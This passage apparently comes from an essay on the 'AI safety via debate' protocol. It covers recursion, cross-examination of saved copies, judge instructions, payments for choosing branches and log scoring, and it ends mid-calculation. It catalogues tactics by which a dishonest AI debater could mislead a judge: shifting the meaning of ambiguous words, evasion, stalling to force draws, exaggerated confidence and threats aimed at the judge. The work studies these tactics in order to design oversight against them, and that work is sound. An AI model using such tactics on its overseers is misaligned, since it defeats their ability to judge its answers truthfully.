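The dishonest debater could also have given the true counts, 4 and 4, and still concluded that there are 9 primes. The honest debater would then have no false count to attack, and would object to the structure of the argument instead. The rules need both kinds of objection because an argument can contain a false claim or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from its claims.

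The example is a very favourable case because a wrong total always comes from a wrong count or a wrong addition, and the judge can settle the last claim by looking at five numbers. In a physics debate, there may be several reasonable ways to split a question, and the smallest claim may still contain a concept the judge has only just heard of.

### What recursion costs

When the debate recurses, most of the earlier argument no longer affects the verdict. The team wanted this because the judge can't evaluate all of it, but the remaining claim may be hard to understand alone. The late-2019 rules give the judge every round in a single document. The judge should focus mostly on the last round but may need to read earlier ones to understand its claims.

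The team kept reducing what the judge had to do. By August 2020, when Barnes asked for outside opponents in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, judges had five minutes to decide the final round. She later described to Filan a format in which the judge sees one question with an answer from each debater, plus the smaller questions and answers that support each side, rather than the whole transcript. The judge then chooses the better answer.

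The debate's structure stops debaters from changing the subject, and a judge who sees only a small part of the debate is less likely to tire or be distracted by something irrelevant. But the judge is also less likely to notice that a debater has used a word in one sense in the first round and in another in the fourth.

Another drawback is that the judge's verdict on one small claim decides the whole debate. If judges get that final claim wrong 10% of the time, debates give the wrong answer 10% of the time, however good the rest of the honest argument was. The honest debater can lose because of a single badly prepared step.

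One of the team's own argument trees shows how easily this can happen. Barnes and Christiano published part of an honest argument about the three icebergs, which had more than 20 claims but reached the bottom of only one branch. According to a note on the tree, the honest debater would probably lose, despite having the correct answer, if the judge had to decide claim number nine, because the claim's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The debater would have to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

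Honest debaters need to know the answer and have an argument that holds up against any challenge the opponent might raise. Practice should help, but they can still lose because of a poor explanation rather than a flaw in the rules.

Barnes and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because the alternative was to ask judges to compare the overall strength of two large arguments. They thought deciding one very small claim was more likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand. This design choice seems right to me, but it means judges can't consider whether an argument makes sense as a whole, as people normally do.

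### True claims with a misleading implication

The air bubble argument takes advantage of this. All three of its claims are true, so a debate that recurses into any of them ends with the dishonest debater defending a fact. The mistake is the suggestion that these facts make the water level fall. Barnes and Christiano describe this as a separate problem, in which the honest debater can't address a misleading implication if they have to pick one of the claims to recurse into.

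The late-2019 rules already allowed objections to the overall structure of an argument. By December 2020, the team had built this idea into every round as an extra question, the meta-debate question. The debaters argue about which of the two main answers is better, "given the questions and answers provided in this round". They can recurse into this question as they can into any other.

In the 2020 format, the claims about the bubble would be answers to three smaller questions: whether an iceberg with a bubble takes up more room than a solid one of the same weight, whether the air escapes when the ice melts, and whether the escaped air still takes up room in the bath. The honest debater would agree with all three answers and choose the meta-debate question.

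The new round would be about whether those answers support "the level falls" or "the level stays the same". The dishonest debater would have to explain the connection they had left unstated. They might say that the bubble makes the iceberg displace more water. That is false because the bubble adds almost no weight, and the honest debater can object. The dispute can then narrow to whether a floating object displaces its own weight in water, which a judge might settle with a quotation from a physics textbook.

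The meta-debate question restores the property that made the prime-counting example work. Suppose a debater supports an answer with three smaller answers. If the main answer is worse than its rival, then at least one of the smaller answers is wrong, or the main answer would be worse even if all three were right. The honest debater can now recurse into any of the three smaller answers or into the step that connects them to the conclusion.

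Debaters have to choose the right question, though. Because of the word "given", the smaller answers count as true in a round about the meta-debate question, even if they are false. In the counting example, the dishonest debater says that there are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. Those counts add up to 9, so an honest debater who chose the meta-debate question would lose, even though 9 is the wrong total. In the bubble example, an honest debater would lose by choosing one of the smaller questions.

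In a new round about the connection, the dishonest debater may support their explanation with more true statements that don't quite establish it, and the honest debater would have to choose the meta-debate question again. Each repetition uses up some of the depth limit. If the debate reaches that limit before the mistake becomes an explicit false claim, the judge has to recognise the bad inference without further help.

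Asking whether a set of answers supports a conclusion also brings back some of the context that recursion removes, because the judge has to read all the answers. A judge can decide whether 7 is prime without knowing anything else about the debate. Rounds about the connection between claims are therefore likely to demand more of the judge than rounds about a single fact.

The rule is logically sound as long as each answer keeps the same meaning in every branch. A dishonest debater can get around it by using a phrase that is true in one sense but supports the conclusion only in another, then choosing whichever sense suits the question the honest debater picks.

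## How cross-examination dealt with ambiguous claims

Barnes and colleagues found that vague wording became a much bigger problem once they introduced recursion. In a free-text debate, the judge sees the whole argument and has some chance of noticing when a word changes its meaning. Recursion separates one small claim from most of the context that would tell a reader what the writer meant.

The 250-character limit made ambiguity worse, since it rarely left enough room to explain an unfamiliar concept precisely. In the physics debates, phrases that looked straightforward often had several reasonable readings, and the result could depend on which one the judge chose.

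Recursion also lets the dishonest debater write a vague claim, see which part of their argument the honest debater attacks, and only then say what the claim meant.

### One phrase with two meanings

Suppose the dishonest debater is defending a false conclusion, Y. They make two claims:

- X is true.
- X implies Y.

The dishonest debater claims that X is true and that X implies Y, but the wording of X allows two readings. On the weak reading, X is true but doesn't imply Y. On the strong reading, X would imply Y but is false. The dishonest debater can defend a true claim either way, by saying they meant the weak reading if the honest debater objects that X is false, or the strong reading if the objection is that X doesn't imply Y. No single reading makes both claims true, but a debate that follows only one branch tests only one of them.

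Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim, then retreats to a modest one when challenged. In an ordinary conversation, a patient listener hears both claims and can point out the switch, but the judge of a recursive debate focuses on one of them because the other belongs to a branch that the debate never entered.

### Does "the iceberg" include the air?

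The problem first came up in a debate about the iceberg with an air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the bath overflows.

An example shows why this is hard to refute. Suppose the iceberg contains one litre of ice, which weighs about 920 grams, and a half-litre bubble that lies entirely below the waterline. The iceberg displaces its own weight in water, which is 920 millilitres. The bubble accounts for 500 millilitres of that and the ice for 420. If the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 920 millilitres of ice are below the surface.

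If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement has more than doubled, from 420 to 920 millilitres, but the water level hasn't changed because the ice has only taken over the space the bubble used to fill. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the bath overflow, but the total was 920 millilitres before the air escaped and is still 920 afterwards.

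The dishonest debater could say they meant only the ice when the honest debater attacked the claim that displacement increases, and the ice and the air when the honest debater attacked the claim that the bath overflows.

Barnes and colleagues found more ambiguities in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg":

| Word or phrase | Reasonable readings |
|---|---|
| "The iceberg" | The ice alone, or the ice and the air inside it |
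| "Due to" | The space that the ice itself takes up below the waterline, or all the water that the weight of the ice pushes aside |
| "Weight" | Mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force that remains because the surrounding air also holds the iceberg up a little |
| "Displacement" | Displacement of water, of air, or of both |

Any one of these could determine whether a statement about the iceberg is correct. A debater who tried to settle all of them in 250 characters would have little room left for an argument.

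### Why the judge can't just punish vagueness

Making debaters lose whenever they say something ambiguous would also penalize honest debaters, who work under the same limits and will inevitably say ambiguous things too. A dishonest debater could then win by finding a phrase with two readings in the honest debater's argument, which is easy to do with almost any short description of a physical situation.

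The honest debater could also ask what the opponent meant. This works when a phrase has only two meanings and one question can separate them. But if the judge can't read enough text to rule out every other reading, the dishonest debater can always switch to one that remains.

A third option is to explain the switch to the judge. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could point out that the opponent first used the claim to show that total displaced water increases, but is now defending only an increase in the water displaced by the ice. The explanation is correct, but to follow it the judge has to compare two rounds and keep track of a distinction they've probably just learned. Barnes and colleagues report that this approach sometimes works but isn't reliable. They also expected the difficulty to get much worse in other subjects, since volume and displacement are fairly simple ideas.

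### Asking someone who doesn't know what happened next

Barnes told Filan that she took the problem to Christiano when she gave up on a written list of every claim. She recalled that he mentioned it to Chelsea Voss, who had done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't have the later knowledge.

Cross-examination has much the same effect as the list, without anyone having to write it. A debater is committed to whatever they would have answered at the time, and the opponent asks only about the few commitments that matter. Barnes described this to Filan as a definition of meaning, in which a statement means what the debater would have said it meant if asked right after writing it.

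A year later, a reader of Barnes and Christiano proposed something closer to the original list, in which each debater would write out a full argument in advance and the other could quote from it. A member of the team replied that this works only for questions with an argument short enough to write down in full. The team hoped debate could also settle questions whose arguments are too large to write down.

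In the late-2019 rules, cross-examination works like this:

1. A debater chooses an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters, roughly 35 words.
2. The question goes to a copy of the debater who wrote the text, as they were immediately after writing it. The copy knows nothing about later rounds.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
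4. The questioner may repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten, to fresh copies.
5. The questioner chooses which answer to show the judge. The question and answer take the place of an argument in the transcript, which also names the debater who answered.

The questioning itself happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes it.

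Asking several copies the same question makes it risky to answer at random. If each copy picks between two readings by chance, ten copies will all give the same answer only about once in 500 tries. If the copies favour one reading even slightly, the questioner will almost certainly get at least one answer with that reading to quote.

The same freedom could also hurt honest debaters if their answers were not consistently clear. If an honest debater's copies word an answer badly one time in ten, an opponent who asks for ten answers has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one badly worded answer to show the judge.

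### Three ways to answer the question

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the space below the waterline taken up by both the ice and the air, or by the ice alone. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater plans to attack. Barnes and colleagues consider three possible replies.

If the dishonest debater answers that the claim refers only to the ice, the honest debater quotes this answer and attacks the step from the claim to the conclusion. The bath overflows only if the total displacement increases, and an increase in the ice's displacement doesn't show that.

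If the answer is that "it" refers to the ice and the air, the honest debater quotes that answer and attacks the claim about sinking. The ice and the air don't sink lower together, because the air escapes.

If the copy refuses to choose a reading or says that neither is right, the honest debater rephrases the question to address the objection. If the copy keeps avoiding the question, the honest debater can show the judge a quotation as evidence of evasion.

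Cross-examination reverses the advantage that recursion had given the dishonest debater. The dishonest debater has to choose a meaning for the ambiguous claim without knowing where the attack will come. The honest debater hears the answer first, and can then attack whichever claim that meaning makes false.

The prime-counting debate has a smaller version of the same problem, in the claim that there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime. But the other group, the numbers up to 5, also includes 5, so 5 is counted twice and the two counts don't add up to the number of primes up to 10. If "between" excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the claim is false because 7 is the only prime in the second group.

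Before raising any objections, the honest debater asks the dishonest debater to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The dishonest debater's answer excludes 5, so the honest debater objects to the count. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the structure of the argument instead.

Cross-examination also helps prevent evasion. In the earlier exchange about uneven ice, the dishonest debater avoided a question by asking what it meant. Under the new rule, a debater can question a copy of the opponent at any point and ask it to take a position. If the copy says that a claim is neither really true nor really false, the opponent can't easily use that claim later, because the honest debater can show the judge the answer. Claims that both sides accept under questioning can serve as common ground for the rest of the debate.

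In their general argument for the rule, which they call "hand-wavy", Barnes and colleagues reason that a dishonest debater must either commit to a complete argument, where the honest debater can find the flaw, or give inconsistent answers, where the honest debater can show the contradiction. The argument does not cover a debater who never says anything specific enough to be wrong or inconsistent. The researchers thought this would be difficult, because an argument needs specific claims, but they accepted that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule. They also worried that the rule could give the dishonest side new ways to delay a debate and force a draw.

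They gave little practical evidence and no figures. They wrote that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, and they published a sample debate in which the copy answers that it meant only the ice. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that cross-examination was the rule she was most pleased with, but an experienced designer's opinion doesn't show how well the rule worked.

### Why the formal version reaches NEXP

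The theoretical evidence is stronger, though it concerns an idealised game. Ordinary debate can settle the problems in PSPACE. When debaters disagree about a long simulation, they keep halving the disputed stretch until only one step is left.

This works only if the judge can read the simulation's state, a description of its condition at a given moment. Barnes and colleagues consider a simulation whose state is longer than the entire transcript. The dishonest debater can then refer to the midpoint only by a label such as "state B", which could stand for an enormous number of different states and so is the formal equivalent of "the iceberg's displacement".

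The honest debater can handle this for one round. The midpoint that follows from the start must differ in at least one digit from the midpoint needed to reach the false ending. The honest debater asks for that digit and then knows which half to attack. But in later rounds, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed section may all be vague labels. No short series of questions can then show which half contains the error, because there are too many combinations of states the labels might describe.

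Cross-examination lets the honest debater ask a copy of the opponent, saved at the start, for any digit of the simulation's state at any moment. If the copy has a settled answer for each digit, its answers form a complete record of the simulation, though nobody has written it down. The record leads to a false result, so it must contain a wrong step. The honest debater keeps halving the record until only that step is left. The step involves only a few digits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater changes one of them to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the saved copy for the same digit and shows the judge the contradiction.

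Cross-examination lets debate settle problems in the class NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). A proposed solution to a NEXP problem may be exponentially long, but a computer can check it in exponential time. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is larger.

For example, imagine a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries and a short program that says which countries share a border. The question is whether three colours are enough to ensure that no two neighbours match. Nobody could write down the full colouring. A dishonest debater could falsely claim that three colours are enough and make up colours as needed, naming two different ones whenever the opponent asked about a pair of neighbours.

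Cross-examination prevents this. The opponent asks one saved copy about one country and another copy about its neighbour. Neither copy knows about the other question, so to avoid contradictions they need to answer from the same colouring, fixed in advance. Since no valid colouring exists, any fixed colouring gives some pair of neighbours the same colour, and the opponent can show the judge that pair.

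The theory of interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power, contains a similar jump. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) reviews the main results. The checker can verify everything in PSPACE with one prover, and everything in NEXP with two provers who can't communicate during the questioning. Police interview suspects separately for the same reason, since people who can't confer find it harder to keep a false story straight. In debate, the saved copy and the current debater correspond to the separated suspects.

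The comparison isn't exact, because the provers in those proofs work together to persuade the checker, whereas in debate an opponent chooses the questions. Gutoski also discusses games between competing teams of provers, which are closer to debate, and reports that they are at least as powerful as an exponential-time algorithm that can call on a solver for NP problems. That is enough to cover NEXP. But in the games he considers, each prover sees only their own messages to the checker, whereas the debate result assumes that the debaters can predict each other.

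In Gutoski's theorem, the two provers on each team can coordinate their answers in ways that ordinary separated people couldn't, though they can't use this to send each other messages. With a single exchange of questions and answers, the checker can then verify only problems in PSPACE, so even this small loosening of the separation removes the whole gain from separating the provers.

### What the proof assumes

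In the map example, the honest debater has to know which of the countless borders the opponent's colouring gets wrong. This requires predicting what the opponent's saved copy will say and having enough computing power to search all its answers. Barnes and colleagues assume that the two debaters are copies of one model, so each knows everything the other knows, including how likely the other is to give each answer when those answers vary.

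A reader questioned this assumption. Two copies that start out the same could spend their effort on different things, just as two copies of a person with separate puzzles would each learn about their own. A team member answered that the debaters should share activations as well as training. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes a particular text, so sharing them would in effect make a single model speak for both sides. The team member added that such details were fairly uncertain.

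Another reader found the separate document with the proof hard to follow and asked for the theorem to be stated in standard complexity theory terms.

The proof also assumes unlimited computing power, as the PSPACE result does. Barnes and Christiano concluded in December 2020 that they had been too optimistic about how much of either result would carry over to limited debaters.

### How much of a debate the judge must read

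Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use "cross-examination" in a different sense in *Debate is efficient with your time*, which studies how many bits of a debate a judge has to read to decide it correctly. The debate itself can be any length, since only the bits the judge reads count.

Their method starts with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that computes the answer. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts her answer or names a gate whose output he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's gate number, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. In a circuit with a million gates, naming a gate takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. If Alice's work contains an error, Bob can always point to it, and if it doesn't, any gate he names will turn out to be correct.

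The same method can shorten debates that already have a judge who reads everything. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's calculation step by step and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge then checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can settle exactly the problems in a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE, in which the judge may also use a fixed reference table of reasonable size for each input length.

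They estimate that the judge needs to read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This figure is a bit loose, because the upper limit depends on the size of the original judge's calculation. If that calculation needs a trillion gates, the method requires 43 bits, which is still very little. No judge can read fewer than 20 bits for a question that depends on every bit of such an input, because a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach only about a million different places. Letting the judge pick places at random saves at most about three bits.

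Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the 2020 writeup for cross-examination, but in their version no one questions a saved copy of a debater or repeats a question to see whether the answer changes. Alice writes out every step where Bob can see it, which is much more like the complete list of claims that Barnes gave up on. The list is manageable here because it records a calculation of limited size and the judge doesn't have to read it. Their result covers the enlarged PSPACE but not NEXP.

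Ambiguity can't arise in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' setting, because each bit is the output of a specific gate in a circuit that everyone knows. A person reading 20 bits of an argument about icebergs would learn nothing, since the meaning of each word depends on the words around it. The result supports the idea behind recursion, that a judge can check one small step and trust the rest, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It doesn't show whether questioning a saved copy stops a debater from switching meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts.

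### Replaying the debate

Human debaters can't be saved and copied, so the team needed rules that would give them the same incentives. One option was good-faith backtracking. If a debater gets an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms how they will answer from then on, and the debate continues from that round, with the questioner free to make different moves.

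If a debate ends without backtracking, each debater must have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, so the result should be the same as if both had committed to their answers in advance. In the December 2020 version, debaters also tell each other as much as possible beforehand about how they will answer, and a debater surprised by an answer can return to the point where the disputed term first appeared.

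The rule depends on both debaters cooperating. A dishonest debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back so that it never finishes. The debaters also have to be open enough about their intentions that they rarely surprise each other. Barnes and colleagues thought it was acceptable to assume good faith because they believed cross-examination would give AI models the right incentives, and they only needed a way for people to act it out.

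That is reasonable for studying the rest of the debate format, but it limits what the human debates can show about cross-examination itself. Under backtracking, the dishonest debater agrees not to change their story, so these debates show what happens if the rule works as intended but can't reveal clever ways to escape it.

### Teams of two

The other substitute relied less on good faith. Alice and Bob each have a partner, and both partners leave the room before the debate starts. Alice and Bob can write notes about what they mean, which both can read but the judge can't. If Alice suspects that Bob changed an answer to suit the later debate, she can challenge it:

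1. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to the statement in question, then answers the same question.
2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate so far and sees both answers without knowing who wrote which.
3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the entire debate.

The two answers should be similar if Bob answered honestly, but if he adjusted his answer to escape an attack, Alice's partner should be able to tell them apart more often than chance.

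Barnes and colleagues published this game without testing it, and a reader quickly found a problem. Even a blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team should challenge as soon as its chance of persuading the judge falls below 50%. Making the challenger lose after a wrong guess wouldn't fix this, because guessing would still give the team a better chance of winning than continuing to argue.

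The reader also pointed out that challenges leak information. Alice's partner gets to read the whole debate, so a dishonest Alice who has given conflicting answers could call a challenge just to show her partner which story to support. If each team could challenge only once, the dishonest team might challenge early to stop the honest team from challenging later.

Another reader called the coin toss a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning. This reader suggested restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions and having Bob's team lose if Bob and his partner gave different answers, so Alice's partner would no longer have to guess. But the reader admitted that Alice could ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree. Someone replied that Bob's team could also agree to answer yes to everything, and proposed randomly reversing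 the questions to prevent this. Yes-or-no answers would also leave no room for Alice's partner to recognize that "dog" and "canine" mean the same thing, or perhaps to notice a difference in wording that matters.

Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version without the guess. When a debater asks a cross-examination question, a teammate of the person being questioned reads the debate only up to the original statement, then answers. This removes the coin toss that the readers objected to, and the teammate's answer can't depend on rounds they haven't seen. It also rewards debaters for writing clear notes about what their statements mean. But teammates aren't copies of each other, so an honest team can still contradict itself because of a misunderstanding. Barnes and Christiano report no results for this version.

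### A game that may never settle

Saving a copy of an AI model is easy, but Barnes and colleagues had a different worry about dishonest debaters. A dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to the opponent, who is looking for the weak point in their argument, but also wants their answers to match those of their saved copies so that the opponent can't expose a contradiction. These aims conflict because the opponent is also a copy of the debater.

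The researchers illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. A team loses if its members choose different moves, and they can't coordinate without the other team finding out. If a team settles on rock, the other team can predict it and play paper. If its members choose at random, they will pick different moves two times out of three and lose. Whatever strategy a team settles on, at least one player has a reason to change.

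Barnes and colleagues thought that the formal version of cross-examination has the same problem and no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. In the map example, the dishonest debater might settle on a colouring with one bad border. The honest debater would learn to ask about that border, and the dishonest debater would then move the mistake elsewhere. The honest debater can keep winning only by adapting each time the mistake moves.

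A proof that the honest side can beat any given dishonest strategy doesn't guarantee that training will settle on honest play. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination might cause strange or unstable behaviour when models learned by playing against themselves. Their debaters were people following rules meant to imitate that process, so the human debates couldn't show whether this would happen.

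## How the judge's question and the scoring were changed

The team changed the judge's instructions and the scoring between 2019 and 2020. A judge has to decide who won even when a debate has narrowed to one small claim with a fixed meaning. Debaters plan their moves around that decision, so the instructions and scoring affect every earlier round.

### The judge's instructions in 2019

Under the late-2019 rules, the judge decides whether a claim together with the objection to it is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Barnes and colleagues told judges to make several assumptions:

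- At least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. If there is compelling evidence that a debater has lied, that debater loses.
- If both debaters accept a claim, it is true.
- If the debate ended early because nobody challenged an objection, the conceded objections were probably valid.
- In that case, there was also no obvious good objection that the debaters failed to raise.

These assumptions help a judge who knows little physics. If both debaters agree that a floating object displaces its own weight in water, the judge can rely on that claim without understanding why it is true. Looking for evidence of a lie is also much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments.

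The first assumption held in the experiments because the researchers assigned the sides, but it might not hold when two copies of a model train against each other. Both copies might accept that an iceberg gets heavier when air escapes from it, and the judge would then treat this as a fact.

Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty remains the best strategy even though the judge's verdicts may be nonsense when both debaters lie. As long as honest play beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, either debater would do better by switching to honesty.

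### Doubts about concessions and training

The team was "pretty sure" that its instruction about concessions was wrong. For example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time if the whole debate depended on it, even if the objection is probably mistaken.

Suppose the objection would succeed 20% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it, their chance of winning falls from 90% to 80%. If conceding it would only lower their chance to 85%, they should concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although it would have failed four times out of five.

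If the judge follows the instruction, conceding hurts a debater more. The honest debater's chance might fall to 60% after a concession, so they would challenge the objection instead. Barnes and colleagues recognised that this was circular, because the right inference from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer. They had not worked out what the judge should do.

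Their other doubt was about training. A model learns through small changes that improve its score. If the judge reliably rewards only completely honest play, a model that tells nine lies instead of ten may gain nothing, so it might never reach the honest strategy that would win.

A reader thought there might be a reward for partial honesty. If many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more often will usually get caught first. For example, if one debater tells a catchable lie in 20% of rounds and the other in 10%, and the debate ends when only one of them is caught in a round, the more honest debater wins about 69% of the time. The reader added that this depends on how judges treat lies about irrelevant points, since a debater who is caught will argue that the point doesn't matter.

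### What should a judge infer from silence?

In July 2020, *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) took up the same problem on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It argued that the judge's instructions have to make truthful play the best strategy, give debaters useful feedback while they are still bad, and be realistic for people to follow.

The simplest instruction to the judge is to pick the side that seems most likely to be right. abramdemski tested it on a debate about the sum of a long list, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Early in training, the judge has no reason to trust the debaters' claims about the sum of each half, so splitting the list doesn't help either side. Catching one debater in a lie also gives the judge little evidence about whose total is right.

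A different problem arises late in training if one debater answers first and the other must give a different answer. The first debater can take the best answer, and a judge who knows this will side with them almost regardless of what either debater says, so the feedback no longer depends on the quality of the arguments.

abramdemski also considered making the first debater caught in a falsehood lose. But a debater could then give a total and refuse to split it. The judge can't check the total, while an opponent who splits the list has made more claims that could turn out to be false.

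Christiano's answer was that the judge's inference should depend on how many rounds are left:

- With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess.
- With N + 1 rounds left and no challenge, the judge assumes that both debaters could have defended all their statements in a debate of N rounds.
- Disagreements about a smaller claim go to recursion, as in the late-2019 rules.

Under these instructions, a debater who refuses to support their total loses to one who does, unless they challenge their opponent's support. This gives debaters a reason to split the list. Christiano didn't say what the judge should infer when two conflicting answers are both defensible in N rounds. He called this "basically the open research question", but he didn't think imprecise instructions were holding the experiments back.

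Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, suggested asking yes-or-no questions and assigning a side to each debater, so that the order of answers would reveal nothing. abramdemski agreed that this greatly reduced the problem. The OpenAI experiments already assigned sides, so their human judges didn't have this problem, but it could arise if trained models choose their own answers.

Christiano also said that when few rounds remain, a judge should have little confidence in claims that are hard to establish directly. "I don't know but I suspect X" is then a better answer than "definitely X". A judge who can only call claims true or false has no good way to reward the more cautious answer.

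### From true claims to better answers

"The king of France is bald" is a standard example of a claim that is hard to call true or false, because France has no king. When Barnes used it in 2021, Filan said it seemed false. It is false if it means there is a king of France and he is bald. But on the same reading, "the king of France has a full head of hair" is false too. If two debaters each defended one of these sentences, the judge would have to choose between two false claims.

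In the December 2020 rules described by Barnes and Christiano, the judge decides which of two answers to a question is better. If the question is whether the king of France is bald, "France has no king" is better than either yes or no. Debaters can also propose different answers to their opponent's smaller questions, and the judge can find two answers indistinguishable.

A reader of the 2019 rules had raised a similar problem, using the example of whether viruses are alive. People mostly dealt with that question by understanding the complications, and they stopped insisting on a yes or no answer. The reader thought judges could declare a tie in such cases, but that a tie wouldn't help with a choice between two actions, because someone still has to choose one.

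The new question also suits debaters who are unsure. Barnes told Filan that an answer like "it's probably this, but it might be that" can beat a confident claim if the debater shows that the opponent is overconfident.

Which answer is better depends on why someone asked. Filan was born and raised in Australia and is an Australian citizen, but lives in the United States. If someone asks whether he is Australian, "yes" is correct, but it is a bad answer if they want to know where he lives. Barnes gave the example of someone who asks whether they are sitting still. In an everyday sense they are, but they are also moving through space very fast.

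Barnes thought it was easier to judge how well an answer would help someone understand a subject or make a decision than to judge whether it technically corresponds to reality. But judging helpfulness brings in the judge's preferences, and soon ethics too, because a debater can argue that an answer is better if it leads the judge to do more good.

This happens in American policy debate. Barnes remembered a team that argued, roughly, that a verdict in its favour would make policy debate look more fun, which would benefit students. The judges then had to consider the consequences of their verdict as well as the original question.

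Filan asked why judges couldn't choose the answer that corresponds more closely to reality. Barnes replied that a debater could still persuade a judge that following this instruction would do harm. She also didn't want to rule out appeals to consequences completely, because people will want to use debate for questions about what they should do, and consequences matter to those questions.

Debaters might also persuade judges to ignore their instructions. Barnes and Hubinger had discussed an example, which Barnes called "kind of silly", in which a debater drops the subject and tells the judge to choose the debater's answer or suffer horribly. She hoped that short statements would make this difficult. She also suggested having monitors look for suspicious persuasion and banning certain kinds of rhetoric.

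The human experiments could reveal little about this risk. Barnes said the team had basically assumed that judges would follow their instructions. Debaters also have little to threaten or promise when the question is a puzzle about icebergs in baths. The screening test for judges measured attention and critical reasoning, not resistance to this sort of pressure.

### Asking the same question for ever

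Picking the next branch at random from the two debaters' proposals was fairer than letting the dishonest debater choose every time. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could keep repeating a question and recursing into it whenever their proposal was picked, so the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

To see how effective this could be, suppose the honest debater must choose five times in a row to reach the flaw, and any choice by the dishonest debater sends the debate back to the start. If each debater is equally likely to choose in each round, the honest debater will need 62 rounds on average. A debate that needs twenty choices in a row, like the one about the primes in a list of a million numbers, would take about two million rounds.

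A depth limit would stop the debate, but probably while the debaters were still stuck on the repeated question. The judge would then have to guess, so the dishonest debater would have forced something close to a draw.

### Paying to choose the branch

Barnes and Christiano's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to pay:

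| Who is willing to pay | What happens |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | The debate ends |
| One debater | That debater pays and chooses where to recurse |
| Both debaters | The format selects one of them at random |

Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and each choice deducts 0.05. If the honest debater needs five rounds to reach a flaw and then wins, they lose 0.25 in deductions and finish with 0.75. If they had refused the deductions and the judge had guessed, they would have received 0.5 on average, so accepting the deductions was worthwhile.

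A dishonest debater who uses five rounds also gives up 0.25, but the honest argument has no flaw to find. If they lose, they end up with −0.25, which is worse than if they had given up nothing. As Barnes explained to Filan, only the honest debater recovers what they gave up, when the opponent's mistake becomes clear.

The rule should also discourage looping. If the dishonest debater keeps returning to a question the judge can already answer, the honest debater can stop offering to pay, since they are happy for the judge to decide that question. The dishonest debater then has to pay for every extra round, and loses when they stop.

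The rule is weaker if a dishonest debater can force a draw. With the same numbers, a draw after five payments leaves them with 0.25, which is better than losing. Stalling is worse than losing only after more than ten payments. The honest debater has the same limit, because after more than ten payments a win is worth less than the 0.5 they would get from a guess. Changing the size of each payment moves both limits together.

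Payments can discourage stalling if the stalling has to last longer than an honest search for the flaw. They would help much less in a debate that always ends after five rounds. The size of the payment also has to suit the question, because twenty choices at 0.05 each would cancel the whole value of a win. Barnes and Christiano say only that the payment should be small.

### Why rewarding wins encourages overconfidence

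Debaters sometimes have to state probabilities, because they aren't certain about a fact or haven't finished working something out. Barnes and Christiano found that they couldn't just award the win to the debater with the better answer.

If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater wins if the claim turns out to be true, because their figure was closer. This happens 98% of the time, so a model trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

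The solution was a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best expected score for reporting their true belief. The rule Barnes and Christiano chose depends on logarithms. Each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be the case. If p is the true probability and a debater says q, their expected score is:

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q = p, so neither exaggeration nor excessive caution helps. In the example, the honest debater's average advantage is:

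0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ −0.020 + 0.106 ≈ 0.086

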